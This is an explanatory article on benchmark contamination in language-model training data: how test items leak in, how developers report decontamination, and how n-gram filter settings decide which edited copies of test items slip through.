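# Benchmark decontamination: checking what developers say they removed against the test data that remained

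## How test items enter training data and what a decontamination claim asserts

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. Each question or task, together with its answer if it has one, is a test item. HumanEval, which tests programming skill, has 164 items, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, has about 14,000. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right.

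People read a model's benchmark score as an estimate of how well it would do on new problems of the same kind. This assumes that the model was not trained on the test items, but often it was. Contamination is the presence of test items, or equivalents of them, in a model's training data. Many developers try to prevent it by decontamination, which means searching the training data for test items and deleting whatever matches. Any contamination that remains is called residual contamination.

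Training runs in stages, and test items can enter at any of them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of general text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Post-training comes later and uses far less data, consisting of example instructions with good responses, preferences between responses, and tasks that a program can score. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is loose. The K2 Team added a middle stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens and mixed in agent transcripts, which many developers save for post-training.

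A model that has trained on a test item can answer it from memory. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave a HumanEval problem to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Baidu, and let it keep generating after its answer. It produced the next four problems of the test set in order, with the benchmark's own solutions and a misspelling ("examble") from the original file, none of which was in the prompt. The model may be able to program well, but its HumanEval score is no longer a valid measure of that ability.

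Contamination distorts scores by different amounts on different benchmarks. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) compared models' accuracy on test items found online with their accuracy on the rest. The gap reached 14% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and 7% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but was minimal on MMLU. A contaminated score is therefore hard to interpret, and subtracting a standard amount would not correct it.

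### Routes of entry

Some developers may cheat, but test items can also enter training data by accident, because benchmarks are small, public and useful, so people copy them. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* that deliberate and accidental contamination have the same effect on a score.

Test items can enter training data through web pages that quote them. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an exact-string search engine over 46 terabytes of internet text and used it to look up items from 24 benchmarks. One web page has an MMLU question about extending a credit period from 30 to 60 days, with all four options and "Ans: A" underneath. A question from OpenbookQA, a school science benchmark, appeared with its answer as an example in a research paper. Some items were online before anyone used them as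 a benchmark, such as the AIME 2024 problems, which come from a mathematics competition. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that new benchmarks help only briefly, because copies soon appear in repositories, forums and derivative datasets.

Code repositories host copies of the test files. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub, the largest public host of code, for every HumanEval prompt and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Developers scrape GitHub for training code, so this is an obvious way for test items to enter training data.

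A test file can be on GitHub without being in any training data. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, which Google researchers had filtered from a crawl of the web. They found test files on GitHub for much of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tasks, but when they searched the unfiltered crawl for phrases from those files, they found no copy of the datasets. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) cited the 2021 study as evidence that C4 contained test sets crawled from GitHub, but that study's appendix contradicts this. Test files on GitHub probably matter most to developers who collect code directly.

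Test items can enter training data through public datasets that label them wrongly. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how this happened with the model Soofi S. Its developers set out to build a question-and-answer dataset by paraphrasing the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, has no training portion, but it is published as a single set with the default label "train" on the hosting site Hugging Face. The developers' script selected data by label, so it included the whole test, in English paraphrase and machine-translated German. Three other benchmarks got in the same way. During the final phase of pretraining, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose from 32.3 to 43.4. Routine monitoring did not reveal the problem because the rise was gradual and no larger than gains on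 other benchmarks. Outsiders found the items by reading the published dataset.

Synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, can reproduce a benchmark without copying it. Matton and colleagues examined evol-instruct, a popular set of about 110,000 programming prompts with model-written solutions, and found many prompts equivalent in meaning to HumanEval problems. When they added the set to the fine-tuning data of a model from their company, Cohere, its HumanEval score rose by 9%. Its score on LBPP, a benchmark of 161 problems they had commissioned for the purpose, did not change. LBPP is also harder, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers could not tell whether the overlap arose because HumanEval problems had entered the generation process or because there are only so many short programming exercises to invent.

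Test items can also enter training data through users. People test commercial models by typing benchmark items into them, and a company that trains on its users' conversations will collect those items. Matton and colleagues gave one commercial system HumanEval prompts that they had cut short until the task was ambiguous, and it still returned the benchmark's exact solution. They offer this as evidence that the items came from user conversations, though the copies on GitHub would explain it just as well.

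It is hard to say in general how these routes compare in volume. About two thirds of the documents that the K2 Team's filter deleted came from four datasets: one of synthetic data, one of public instruction data and two of web text.

### Questions, answers and background text

A matching document may contain the question alone, the question with its answer, or only background text that the question draws on. In a 2021 study, Dodge and colleagues called the first case input contamination and the second input-and-label contamination. The difference matters because a model can memorize a question and answer as a pair, while seeing the question alone mostly makes the wording familiar to it.

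When test questions appear in web text, their answers usually appear with them. Li and colleagues found 678 MMLU items (4.8%) on web pages without the answer and 3,399 (24.3%) with it, and most of the models they tested scored highest on items whose answers were also online. The proportion of items without answers varies by corpus. Among the items that Xu and colleagues matched, about 11% appeared without an answer in DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text, compared with 30% in an unfiltered crawl from January 2025.

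A benchmark's overlap rate can be ambiguous, because its background text may appear in training data far more often than its questions do. In QNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, each item pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia, and the model must decide whether the sentence answers the question. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for word-for-word matches and found 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions.

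Researchers disagree about which of these cases count as contamination. Sainz and colleagues include background text, and even exposure to the instructions given to a benchmark's annotators. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines contamination as leakage of information that gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one item. A question without its answer normally gives no such signal, but Li and colleagues count it because familiarity with the input may already help. In practice, decontamination targets the items themselves, since a developer who also deleted all background text would have to discard much of Wikipedia.

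### Intent, execution and residue

A developer who writes "we decontaminated our training data" may be describing what the filter was supposed to remove or what it did remove, but readers tend to take this as a claim about what test data remains. The K2 Team reported enough detail to distinguish among the three.

The team scanned its data for items from 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 whose scores it reports. The filter deleted 88,625 documents from 30 datasets. It also found 8,462 documents in two more datasets, but the team had not finished removing them when it compiled its figures. The remaining data includes matches to the other benchmarks, documents that scored just under the filter's threshold, and any paraphrased or translated items, which the team says its method will not find. Nobody knows how many paraphrases there are, because a filter cannot count what it fails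 to match, so a long list of deletions is weak evidence that the data is clean.

Developers can intend to exclude test data and still train on it by mistake. OpenAI meant to remove test items from GPT-3's training data in 2020, but a bug left some in. The Soofi S developers meant to exclude test sets, but their script included four. They then began checking each dataset against a list of approved portions and screening the final training mixture for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that also occur in their benchmarks. The approved list addresses the cause of the mistake, but the n-gram screen would probably have missed most of the GPQA items, since those were paraphrases and translations.

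A decontamination claim may also cover less data than it seems to. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a training corpus machine-translated from English into 36 languages, and a multi-stage procedure for decontaminating the English source documents. The authors applied that procedure only to the text for one controlled experiment. They state that the released corpus is not decontaminated, but someone who read only the description of the method could think it was.

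Many reports instead describe flagging test items after training, which doesn't change the data the model learned from. The developers search the training data for each test item, mark the items that match, and compare the model's score on those with its score on the clean subset. *HRM-Text* (2026), a report on two small models, concedes that contamination may persist in the public data used to train them. It therefore measures how much of each item overlaps with that data, classes an item as clean below 20% and dirty from 80% upward, and reports scores by group. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the larger model still scored 81.1 on 5,904 items with no overlap.

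*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which covers two models from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that a filter removed 20,671 samples from the post-training data. These samples made up only about 0.09% of the data but matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions that the developers had checked. The share of questions is more useful for interpreting a score. Removal counts also differ from flagging counts, because a model never saw the removed samples but may well have learned items that were flagged but left in the data.

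### Why outsiders can check this filter, and where they cannot

Most claims about filtering training data are hard to test, but a claim to have removed a benchmark is easier to check because the texts to remove form a finite, known list. An outsider can download the 164 HumanEval problems, search the training data for each one, and show the developer any that remain. No complete list exists for inappropriate content, so C4's developers used a stand-in and dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Anyone can verify that those words are gone, but not that the inappropriate content is. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found medicine and religion among the pornography and hate speech. They add that human annotators would have trouble agreeing on what such a filter should remove.

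Checking a decontamination claim against the training data requires access to that data. *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorts models by how much of their training data outsiders can see. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an open-data model, whose training data is public and searchable. Llama, Mistral and Qwen offer partial access, and the training data for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is closed. A developer may also release data for only some stages of training. The K2 Team published its pretraining data, but for the later stages it released the programs that generate the data instead, and running them again may not produce the same text.

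Without access to developers' training data, Li and colleagues searched the web for each test item and then checked whether Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on, had indexed the page. A match shows that a developer could have collected the item, but not that it remained in a particular model's training data, because the developer may have filtered the page out. The same caution applies to the rates that Xu and colleagues report for raw crawls.

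Even with open data, checking for test items requires a definition of "the same item." Xu and colleagues call an item dirty when at least 80% of its 50-character stretches occur somewhere in the corpus. By that rule, the Pile, a large public training corpus, contains no HumanEval problems. Matton and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Riddell and colleagues that searched the same corpus with plagiarism detectors for code and found 12.2% of the problems. Both results can be right, because renaming a few variables can prevent a character match without changing the solution. A loose rule can produce false matches. "Where do you buy vegetables?" is a complete question in one common-sense benchmark, and the exact search matched it to an unrelated scrap of dialogue. No search for shared text can find semantic duplicates, which teach the solution in different words. Anyone who checks a claim should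 therefore start with the developer's own definition of a match, then ask whether it was too narrow.

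## Reading a published claim: what developers report and what they leave out

A sentence such as "we decontaminated our training data" gives a reader nothing to test. To repeat the search, an outsider needs the answers to six questions:

1. What unit of text did the developer compare?
2. How much of it had to match?
3. Which benchmarks did the search cover?
4. Which stages of training did it cover?
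5. What did the developer do with a match?
6. What did the developer measure afterwards?

Most developers compare n-grams, but they use different lengths. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed the methods behind several earlier models and found that 13 tokens was the most common length, though Google used 8 for PaLM and OpenAI used stretches of 50 characters for GPT-4. A shorter unit catches more copies but also more coincidental matches, and even a long one can match text that has nothing to do with the test. For example, the researchers found a stretch of HumanEval in the Pile that was just 13 words from the standard definition of a prime number.

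A threshold means little unless the developer also reports the overlap formula. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 12-word sentence with ten three-word n-grams, three of which also occur in the training data. Under binary overlap, where one shared n-gram is enough, the sentence counts as a match. Jaccard overlap is the share of the sentence's n-grams that match, here 3/10. Token overlap is the share of its words that lie inside a matching n-gram, here 7/12. With a threshold of 50%, the sentence would count as clean under Jaccard overlap but as contaminated under token overlap.

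*L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a very small model trained on a single GPU, describes its filtering rule almost completely. The filter rejected a training example if it shared a 13-gram with a test item and the longest common subsequence of the two texts reached a ratio of 0.60. (A common subsequence is a series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.) The report doesn't say which text's length to divide by, so someone rebuilding the filter would have to guess. Alibaba used a similar rule for its model Qwen2 and specified the shorter text.

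Developers often check their training data for fewer benchmarks than they report scores on. By Zhang and colleagues' count, OpenAI published GPT-4's results on eight public test sets and an overlap analysis for six of them. Qwen2's developers published results on 14 and an overlap analysis for eight. Apple gave overlap information for 24 benchmarks but had filtered its training data against only 12.

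It matters which training stages the developers searched, because a model can be contaminated even if the data from one stage is clean. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a search of the roughly 9 million examples used to fine-tune a model. The developers started from an existing base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and a search of the fine-tuning data cannot find any test items that the base model had already learned in pretraining.

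A benchmark can also influence a model without being in its training data. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of how recent models depend on earlier models and datasets, points to a training configuration for NVIDIA's Nemotron models that lists part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, as validation data. NVIDIA also reports LiveCodeBench results. Developers use validation scores to decide which version of a model to keep, so the benchmark may have influenced that choice in a way that a search of the training data would not reveal.

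After finding matches, a developer can delete them or leave them in place and adjust the test. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact models for robots and similar devices, describes the second approach. Its developers built cleaned versions of their test sets, and most scores stayed within 2.5 points of the originals. They conclude that contamination had little effect, but that conclusion depends on how well their matching method found the contaminated items.

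Developers should claim no more than they measured. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pretraining corpus, reports that an n-gram search for nine benchmarks matched 243 of about 62 million documents. The developers removed those documents and call the remaining data "contamination-free". A testable version would be that no remaining document exceeds their threshold for n-gram overlap with any item from the nine benchmarks. The developers of *L20-Edu-135M* removed 23 examples and described the result more carefully, as "not a proof of zero contamination".

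The answers to the six questions are not always in one place. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* found information about benchmark use scattered across model cards, dataset cards and figure captions. It also describes how the open-source project LLM360 documented its mathematics corpus, MegaMath, more clearly, with a file for each excluded benchmark and, in some cases, the n-gram rule applied to the benchmark's questions and answers. Outsiders can start from those files instead of guessing which version of a benchmark the developers used.

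### Eight reports compared

The table applies the six questions to eight reports, with the unit and threshold in one column. The last column lists what a reader still could not conclude even if the developers did everything they describe. The rows for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 rely mainly on Zhang and colleagues' summaries.

| Report | What counts as a match | Benchmarks | Stage | Action | Measured afterwards | Left open |
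|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | One shared 13-gram | Those it was tested on | Pretraining | Removed, with a later overlap check | Overlap by 8- to 13-grams | Items that a bug left in |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Share of an item's tokens inside matching 8-grams, with a cut-off set per benchmark | 15 | Pretraining | Flagged | Estimated gain in score | Post-training data |
| *FLUX* (2026) | N-gram similarity score above a set threshold | 9 | Pretraining | Removed | 243 documents matched | Paraphrases, other benchmarks |
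| *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) | Shared 13-gram and subsequence ratio of 0.60 | 6 | Final data filter | Removed | 23 examples removed | Paraphrases, other benchmarks |
| *Rufus-Air* (2026) | N-gram and embedding matches, with manual review | Include AIME and SWE-bench | Fine-tuning | Removed, with borderline cases | 68 confirmed pairs | The base model's pretraining data |
| *IronLLM* (2026) | N-gram and embedding matches | "Major" benchmarks | Training corpus | Cleaned test sets | Most scores within 2.5 points | Exact procedure, left to an appendix |
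| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) | A model judge's severity rating of 3 or 4 out of 4 | 30 | Post-training | Removed | Samples removed, questions matched | Pretraining data |
| *K2-Horizon* (2026) | Overlap score of 0.85, starting from a shared 8-gram | 208 searched, 18 cleaned | Pretraining datasets | Removed, unfinished for two datasets | Matches and documents | Paraphrases, translations, number of items matched |

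Developers who removed text mostly report counts, while those who flagged test items report effects on scores. This is because a developer who deletes every match before training has no contaminated items left to compare with the clean ones. To measure the filter's effect, the developer would have to train a second model on the unfiltered data, which is expensive for a large model.

Unlike the other rules, Llama 3.1's rule ties the contamination threshold to the effect of contamination on scores. For each benchmark, Meta's researchers tried different values and kept the one that gave the largest significant difference between the model's estimated performance on clean items and on the whole test. An item therefore needs a different amount of overlap on each benchmark to count as contaminated, which makes the rates hard to compare.

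### K2-Horizon in detail

*K2-Horizon* covers more of the six questions than most reports, so its gaps are easier to see. Its developers used decon, a search tool from the Allen Institute for AI, with a few changes. The tool splits each test item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a background passage. It then searches every training document for a run of tokens that also occurs in a question. The default run length is five tokens, but the team required eight.

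The tool extends the match token by token from that starting point and scores the overlap. Rare n-grams count for more than common ones, and short items must match more closely than long ones. The team deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher, rather than just the matching passage. A page that reproduces a question without its answer scores lower than a page with both, so some question-only pages may fall below the cut-off.

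In the datasets where removal was complete, the search found 197,149 matches, each pairing one document with one test item. About 172,000 scored 0.95 or higher, so the filter mostly caught near-exact copies. The other 25,000 or so scored between 0.85 and 0.95. The team doesn't report how many documents scored just under the 0.85 threshold, which would show how much the results depended on that threshold.

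The search found no matches for GPQA Diamond or the AIME 2025 competition problems. These results do not rule out contamination, because the search misses paraphrases and translations, the forms in which GPQA entered the training data of Soofi S. This limitation is particularly important for *K2-Horizon* because about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining data are synthetic and the corpus includes question-and-answer pairs machine-translated into nine languages.

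The team describes the 18 benchmarks it cleaned as those it reports results on. Most are established tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval+. But the report's introduction leads with scores on benchmarks outside the 18, including Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, and SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test of understanding code repositories. The 18 also exclude Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which, according to the introduction, the largest model lags. The removal counts are therefore no evidence of whether contamination affected those scores.

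The team also chose its mixture of pretraining data partly by predicting scores on 13 benchmarks, four of which (HellaSwag, PIQA, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande) are not on the cleaned list. If one kind of data contained more copies of those tests, it could have looked more useful than it was. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the removal counts cannot rule it out.

The unfinished removal also matters more than its size suggests. The team had yet to clean two datasets, an Arabic corpus and a set of reasoning examples in the style of fine-tuning data, which held another 12,616 matches. The reasoning dataset had the highest contamination rate of all, at 0.026% of its documents. In describing its filter, the team does not make clear whether it finished the removal before training began, so a reader cannot tell whether the models were trained on those documents.

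### Two denominators

The *K2-Horizon* team writes that contamination is rare in all its data. In 35 of the 37 datasets with any match, it affected 0.01% of training documents or fewer. The share of benchmark items that appeared somewhere in the training data matters more for a score than the share of training documents affected.

The two rates can differ enormously because training sets are much larger than benchmarks. NVIDIA's figures in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* imply a post-training set of about 23 million samples. If each of the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 benchmark appeared once in that set, about 0.002% of the training samples and 100% of the test problems would be contaminated.

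NVIDIA reports contamination both as a share of training samples and as a share of benchmark questions, which is unusual. The samples its filter removed made up about 0.09% of the post-training data but matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total. Of the removed samples, 14,793 came from supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) and 5,878 from reinforcement learning (training on rewarded tasks). The contamination rate before filtering was more than 60 times as high when measured by questions as when measured by samples.

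Even 6.0% is an average over very different benchmarks, so a reader who wants to interpret one score needs the figure for that benchmark. The filter matched a quarter of MATH-500 and about 15% each of IFBench, which measures how well a model follows instructions, and KernelBench, which asks for efficient code for graphics chips. Eight of the 30 benchmarks, mostly recent ones for agents or expert-level knowledge, had no matches. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions, accounted for 1,254 of the matched questions. That is about 10% of its questions, compared with about 3% across all the other benchmarks combined.

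These percentages describe the contamination in the data before NVIDIA removed it. They show how badly the scores of a model trained on the unfiltered data might have been affected, and which benchmarks had spread furthest through the company's sources.

Other reports show the same gap between the contaminated share of the corpus and the contaminated share of the benchmark. *FLUX* describes its overall contamination rate as negligible relative to the size of the corpus, and only 243 of 62 million documents, or about 0.0004%, were contaminated. But the 117 documents that matched MMLU contained 322 of its questions, more than 2% of the benchmark.

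*K2-Horizon* does not report enough to work out the rate per test item. It lists 117,227 matches for MMLU, which has about 14,000 items. Those matches could cover nearly the whole test about eight times over, or they could be thousands of copies of a few popular questions. The number of matches per document hints at how the items got in. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had 5,218 matches in 966 documents, or more than five per document, which suggests lists of problems copied together. Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, had about one match per document, which suggests separate pages about single problems. The team logged every line it removed, so it could presumably count the distinct items too.

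Counts of matches can also overstate contamination. *Rufus-Air* reports 11,874 candidate matches for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The developers traced them to standard testing code in a single task, judged them harmless and kept the examples. They did confirm 68 matching pairs, involving 58 training examples. Most of these were exact or lightly reformatted copies of problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition with only 30 problems a year. They removed 658 examples because they also deleted every borderline case, bringing the total removed from the fine-tuning data to 4,187. A reader who saw only that total might think the data had been far more contaminated than the developers' review found. Even so, the 58 examples could matter, because a few dozen are enough to cover a whole AIME test.

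### How many developers report overlap

Detailed reports like these are not typical. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the flagship models of 30 developers and asked whether the public could tell how much each model's training data overlapped with the tests its developer reported results on. They chose the term "train-test overlap" partly because they do not think overlap is always a fault. They took the models from a public MMLU leaderboard, added others they considered influential, and counted only results released before September 2024.

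For each model, the researchers collected the papers, technical reports and company web pages that gave benchmark results, then read them and searched for words such as "contamination", "overlap" and "gram". A model scored 1 if its training data was public, or if its developer had published a meaningful overlap figure for its benchmarks and a clear account of the method. Otherwise it scored 0. The researchers then wrote to every developer whose model scored 0 and invited them to object or publish more.

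Nine models scored 1. Four of them, from the Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI, Together AI and the BigCode project, had open training data. The other five were OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra X and Apple's model for Apple Intelligence. Alibaba, Writer and Apple supplied the necessary information only after the researchers asked for it, so without those requests only six models would have scored 1. Of the 21 models that scored 0, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did so because Google gave too little detail about its method. The survey found no analysis for the other 20.

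The requirements for a score of 1 were lenient. The researchers did not judge whether a developer's method was good, and they accepted an analysis that covered only some of the reported benchmarks. They also treated a developer that had filtered its data in advance as having reported zero overlap, even though a filter can fail to run properly and can miss test data that its rule does not match. The survey is best read as a count of developers who had published something specific enough to examine.

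Zhang and colleagues argue that any developer who publishes results on a public test set should also publish overlap statistics for that test or release the training data. They compare this to expecting statisticians to publish confidence intervals. The developer would still choose the benchmarks and the method for measuring overlap. The researchers concede that n-gram statistics miss paraphrases and translations, but argue that searching the training data has far fewer limitations than guessing at overlap from a model's answers.

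They had also tried a more ambitious protocol, in which outsiders would publish a standard set of tests and a script, and the developer would run the script on its private training data. The developer would return only an overlap figure for each test item, so the training text would never leave the company. From these figures, the outsiders would calculate and publish one for each benchmark. One developer, Writer, ran the script on its pretraining and instruction data and found some overlap with 13 of 27 test sets. Meta and Cohere also showed interest, but most developers did not take part.

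*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse result than the earlier survey. It scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its evaluations. Even IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 overall, did not. The 13 included OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, which had each scored 1 in the earlier survey.

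This does not prove that those four became more secretive about overlap, because the index used different criteria and, in most cases, probably newer models. Across the index, the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though the indicators were revised in between. The 13 developers in the index also did not include NVIDIA or the Institute of Foundation Models, whose 2026 reports give some of the fullest removal counts.

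### Why developers say so little

Developers have said little publicly about why they leave out overlap figures. Most accounts come from researchers who asked them for the figures. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of their standard protocol to a lack of incentives. This is plausible, since a developer loses little by publishing nothing but casts doubt on its own scores if it publishes a high overlap figure.

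Confidentiality also seems to play a part. Almost all the developers who discussed the protocol were willing to share overlap figures for individual test items, but without identifying the items or revealing the matching text. Only one was willing to share the n-grams themselves. Developers may object less to the measurement than to exposing what is in their training data.

One practical obstacle is that searching several terabytes of text takes a lot of computing, and with one developer the researchers managed to run an early version of the protocol but never a later one. They also suspect that some companies do not keep a precise record of what data they used at each stage of training, in which case those companies could not give a reliable overlap figure even if they wanted to.

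The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored near the middle (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). Wan and colleagues similarly suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. The researchers do not expect market pressure to improve disclosure on many of the weakest topics, and think governments should consider requiring it.

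## Rebuilding an n-gram filter and seeing what its settings let through

*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) says n-gram matching is popular because it is simple and works on very large corpora. An outsider can rebuild such a filter with a short program. The filter is worth rebuilding because small changes in its settings decide whether a lightly edited copy of a test item stays in the training data.

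*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on one of the Allen Institute's open-data models, treats decontamination as an approximate search for one text inside another. The aim is to find training text that derives from a test item, while ignoring coincidental overlap and the source material the item was based on. But an n-gram filter can only count shared wording and has no record of where a text came from.

### Preparing the test items

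The program first normalises the text, converting it to a standard form so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes a full procedure for an open pretraining dataset of 211 billion tokens. The procedure merges variant forms of the same character, converts everything to lower case, splits the text into tokens and removes stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) checked four web corpora with a lighter procedure that strips punctuation but keeps capitals and stop words.

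Removing stop words lets the filter match a copy in which someone has changed "a" to "the". It also shortens the items, so a brief question may have too few words left to search for. Stripping punctuation works better for prose than for code, where it deletes brackets and operators and can make different programs look alike.

The developer also has to choose whether to count words, tokens or characters. Thirteen words are usually longer than 13 tokens, because tokenizers split rare words into pieces, so a "13-gram" match may require more shared text in one report than in another. Counting words doesn't depend on a tokenizer, but it works badly for Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words. Xu and colleagues used 50-character stretches, one starting at each word, which don't depend on a tokenizer either.

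The program then cuts each item into overlapping n-grams. An item of L tokens has L − n + 1 of them, so a 60-token question has 48 n-grams when n is 13. An item with fewer than n tokens has none, so the program skips it without warning. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) gives the example of SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, many of them under eight words long. An 8-gram filter cannot check those, and a much shorter n-gram would match ordinary phrases.

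One remedy is to search for the whole item as well. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes an exact-match search followed by an 8-gram search, and the exact match can at least find verbatim copies of short items. Another remedy is to join the parts of an item. Kim and colleagues indexed each item's passage, question and answer options as one text. This makes short items searchable, but an n-gram that runs from the question into the options matches only pages that print them in the same order and layout. Kim and colleagues found no matches for CommonsenseQA, whose questions are mostly a single sentence, possibly in part because of this layout requirement.

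Some n-grams in a benchmark are not distinctive, so developers exempt them. Nguyen and colleagues use search patterns to drop exam instructions and formatting. They also subtract every n-gram that occurs in the benchmark's training portion. Developers may legitimately train on that portion, and *MixtureVitae* includes the training problems of GSM8K. Without the subtraction, any phrase common to the training and test portions would flag permitted data. But if a test item also appears in the training portion, the subtraction removes its n-grams from the index, and the filter can no longer find that item anywhere.

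*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a small model from Microsoft, describes a list of 13-grams that are common in Wikipedia and the training set, and that the filter is meant to leave in place. The list prevents many pointless deletions. Depending on how common a phrase must be to get on the list, it could also exempt popular test items, such as HumanEval's prompts, which have many copies on GitHub.

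### Indexing and scanning

Next, the program converts each n-gram into a hash, a number computed from its tokens, and stores the hashes in a table. Comparing numbers is much faster than comparing strings. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) used a rolling hash, which saves further work. For each new n-gram, the program subtracts the contribution of the token that drops out and adds that of the new token, instead of recomputing the whole hash.

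Benchmarks are small enough that a table of their n-grams fits in memory. Kim and colleagues built one covering 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' published pseudocode, the program loads the test n-grams first, then reads the training data once, cutting each document into n-grams and looking each one up in the table. To add a benchmark later, a developer has to read the training data again.

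The training documents must go through the same normalisation as the test items. If only one side is converted to lower case, most verbatim copies will fail to match and the corpus will look nearly clean. An outsider can test for this mistake by planting a few known items in a sample and checking that the filter finds them.

The scan lists the n-grams that each document shares with each test item. The developer then needs a rule for how many shared n-grams are enough to count as contamination.

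### What a few edits do

Changing one token changes every n-gram that contains it, up to n of them, so matches on long n-grams are easily broken. The following example uses the author's own arithmetic for an imaginary 60-token test item copied into a training document with a few single-token substitutions.

| Tokens changed | 20-grams that survive (of 41) | 13-grams that survive (of 48) | 8-grams that survive (of 53) |
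|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 (100%) | 48 (100%) | 53 (100%) |
| 30 | 21 (51%) | 35 (73%) | 45 (85%) |
| 20 and 40 | 1 (2.4%) | 22 (46%) | 37 (70%) |
| 13, 26, 39 and 52 | 0 | 0 | 21 (40%) |

Suppose the filter uses 20-grams, the length Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, and removes any training document that shares at least 40% of a test item's n-grams. It catches the copy with one edit in the middle. With two edits, at tokens 20 and 40, only the last 20-gram still matches, so the copy stays in the training data even though 58 of its 60 tokens are unchanged.

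A rule that needs only one shared 13-gram, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, catches the copy with two edits because 22 of the 13-grams are unchanged. Avoiding a match takes at least four edits, for example at tokens 13, 26, 39 and 52, which leave no unchanged run longer than 12 tokens. The smallest number of substitutions that leaves no shared n-gram is the item's length in tokens divided by n, rounded down. For this item it is three with 20-grams, four with 13-grams and seven with 8-grams.

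These are worst cases, because the edits fall where they destroy the most n-grams. Two adjacent edits in the middle of the item would destroy only 21 of the 20-grams and leave 49%. But a page that renames the people in a word problem, or a forum post with typing errors, may well spread its changes across the text even if nobody is trying to evade a filter. A full paraphrase changes far more, and *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found that n-gram matching often misses rephrased items.

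Some filters use two n-gram lengths. *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes one that treats a 13-gram match as contamination and then counts shared 7-grams in documents that have no such match. The copy with four edits would have no 13-gram match but would still share 26 of its 54 7-grams (48%), so its removal would depend on the 7-gram threshold.

### What the overlap is divided by

The effect of a percentage threshold also depends on the denominator. A training page of 2,000 tokens has 1,981 20-grams. If it contains a 60-token test item word for word, the two texts share 41 20-grams, which is 100% of the item's but 2.1% of the page's. A filter with a 40% threshold would remove the page if it divided by the item's total and keep it if it divided by the page's.

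Some developers measure overlap as a share of the training document's n-grams. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes running the Big Friendly Filter, an open-source tool, on RedPajama, a public pretraining corpus. With its default settings, the tool discards a document only if at least 80% of its 13-grams occur in the evaluation set. It removed 614,259 GitHub files, about 2% of those in the corpus, but none of the 476,276,019 Common Crawl documents.

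The rule made sense for that project because the evaluation sets came from the Pile and consisted of whole documents. It would be nearly useless for a benchmark of short questions, because a page containing the 60-token item could hold only 12 other tokens before the overlap fell below 80%, unless the rest of the page also matched something. If a report gives "13-grams, 80%" without the denominator, readers can't tell whether the filter was reasonable or let nearly everything through.

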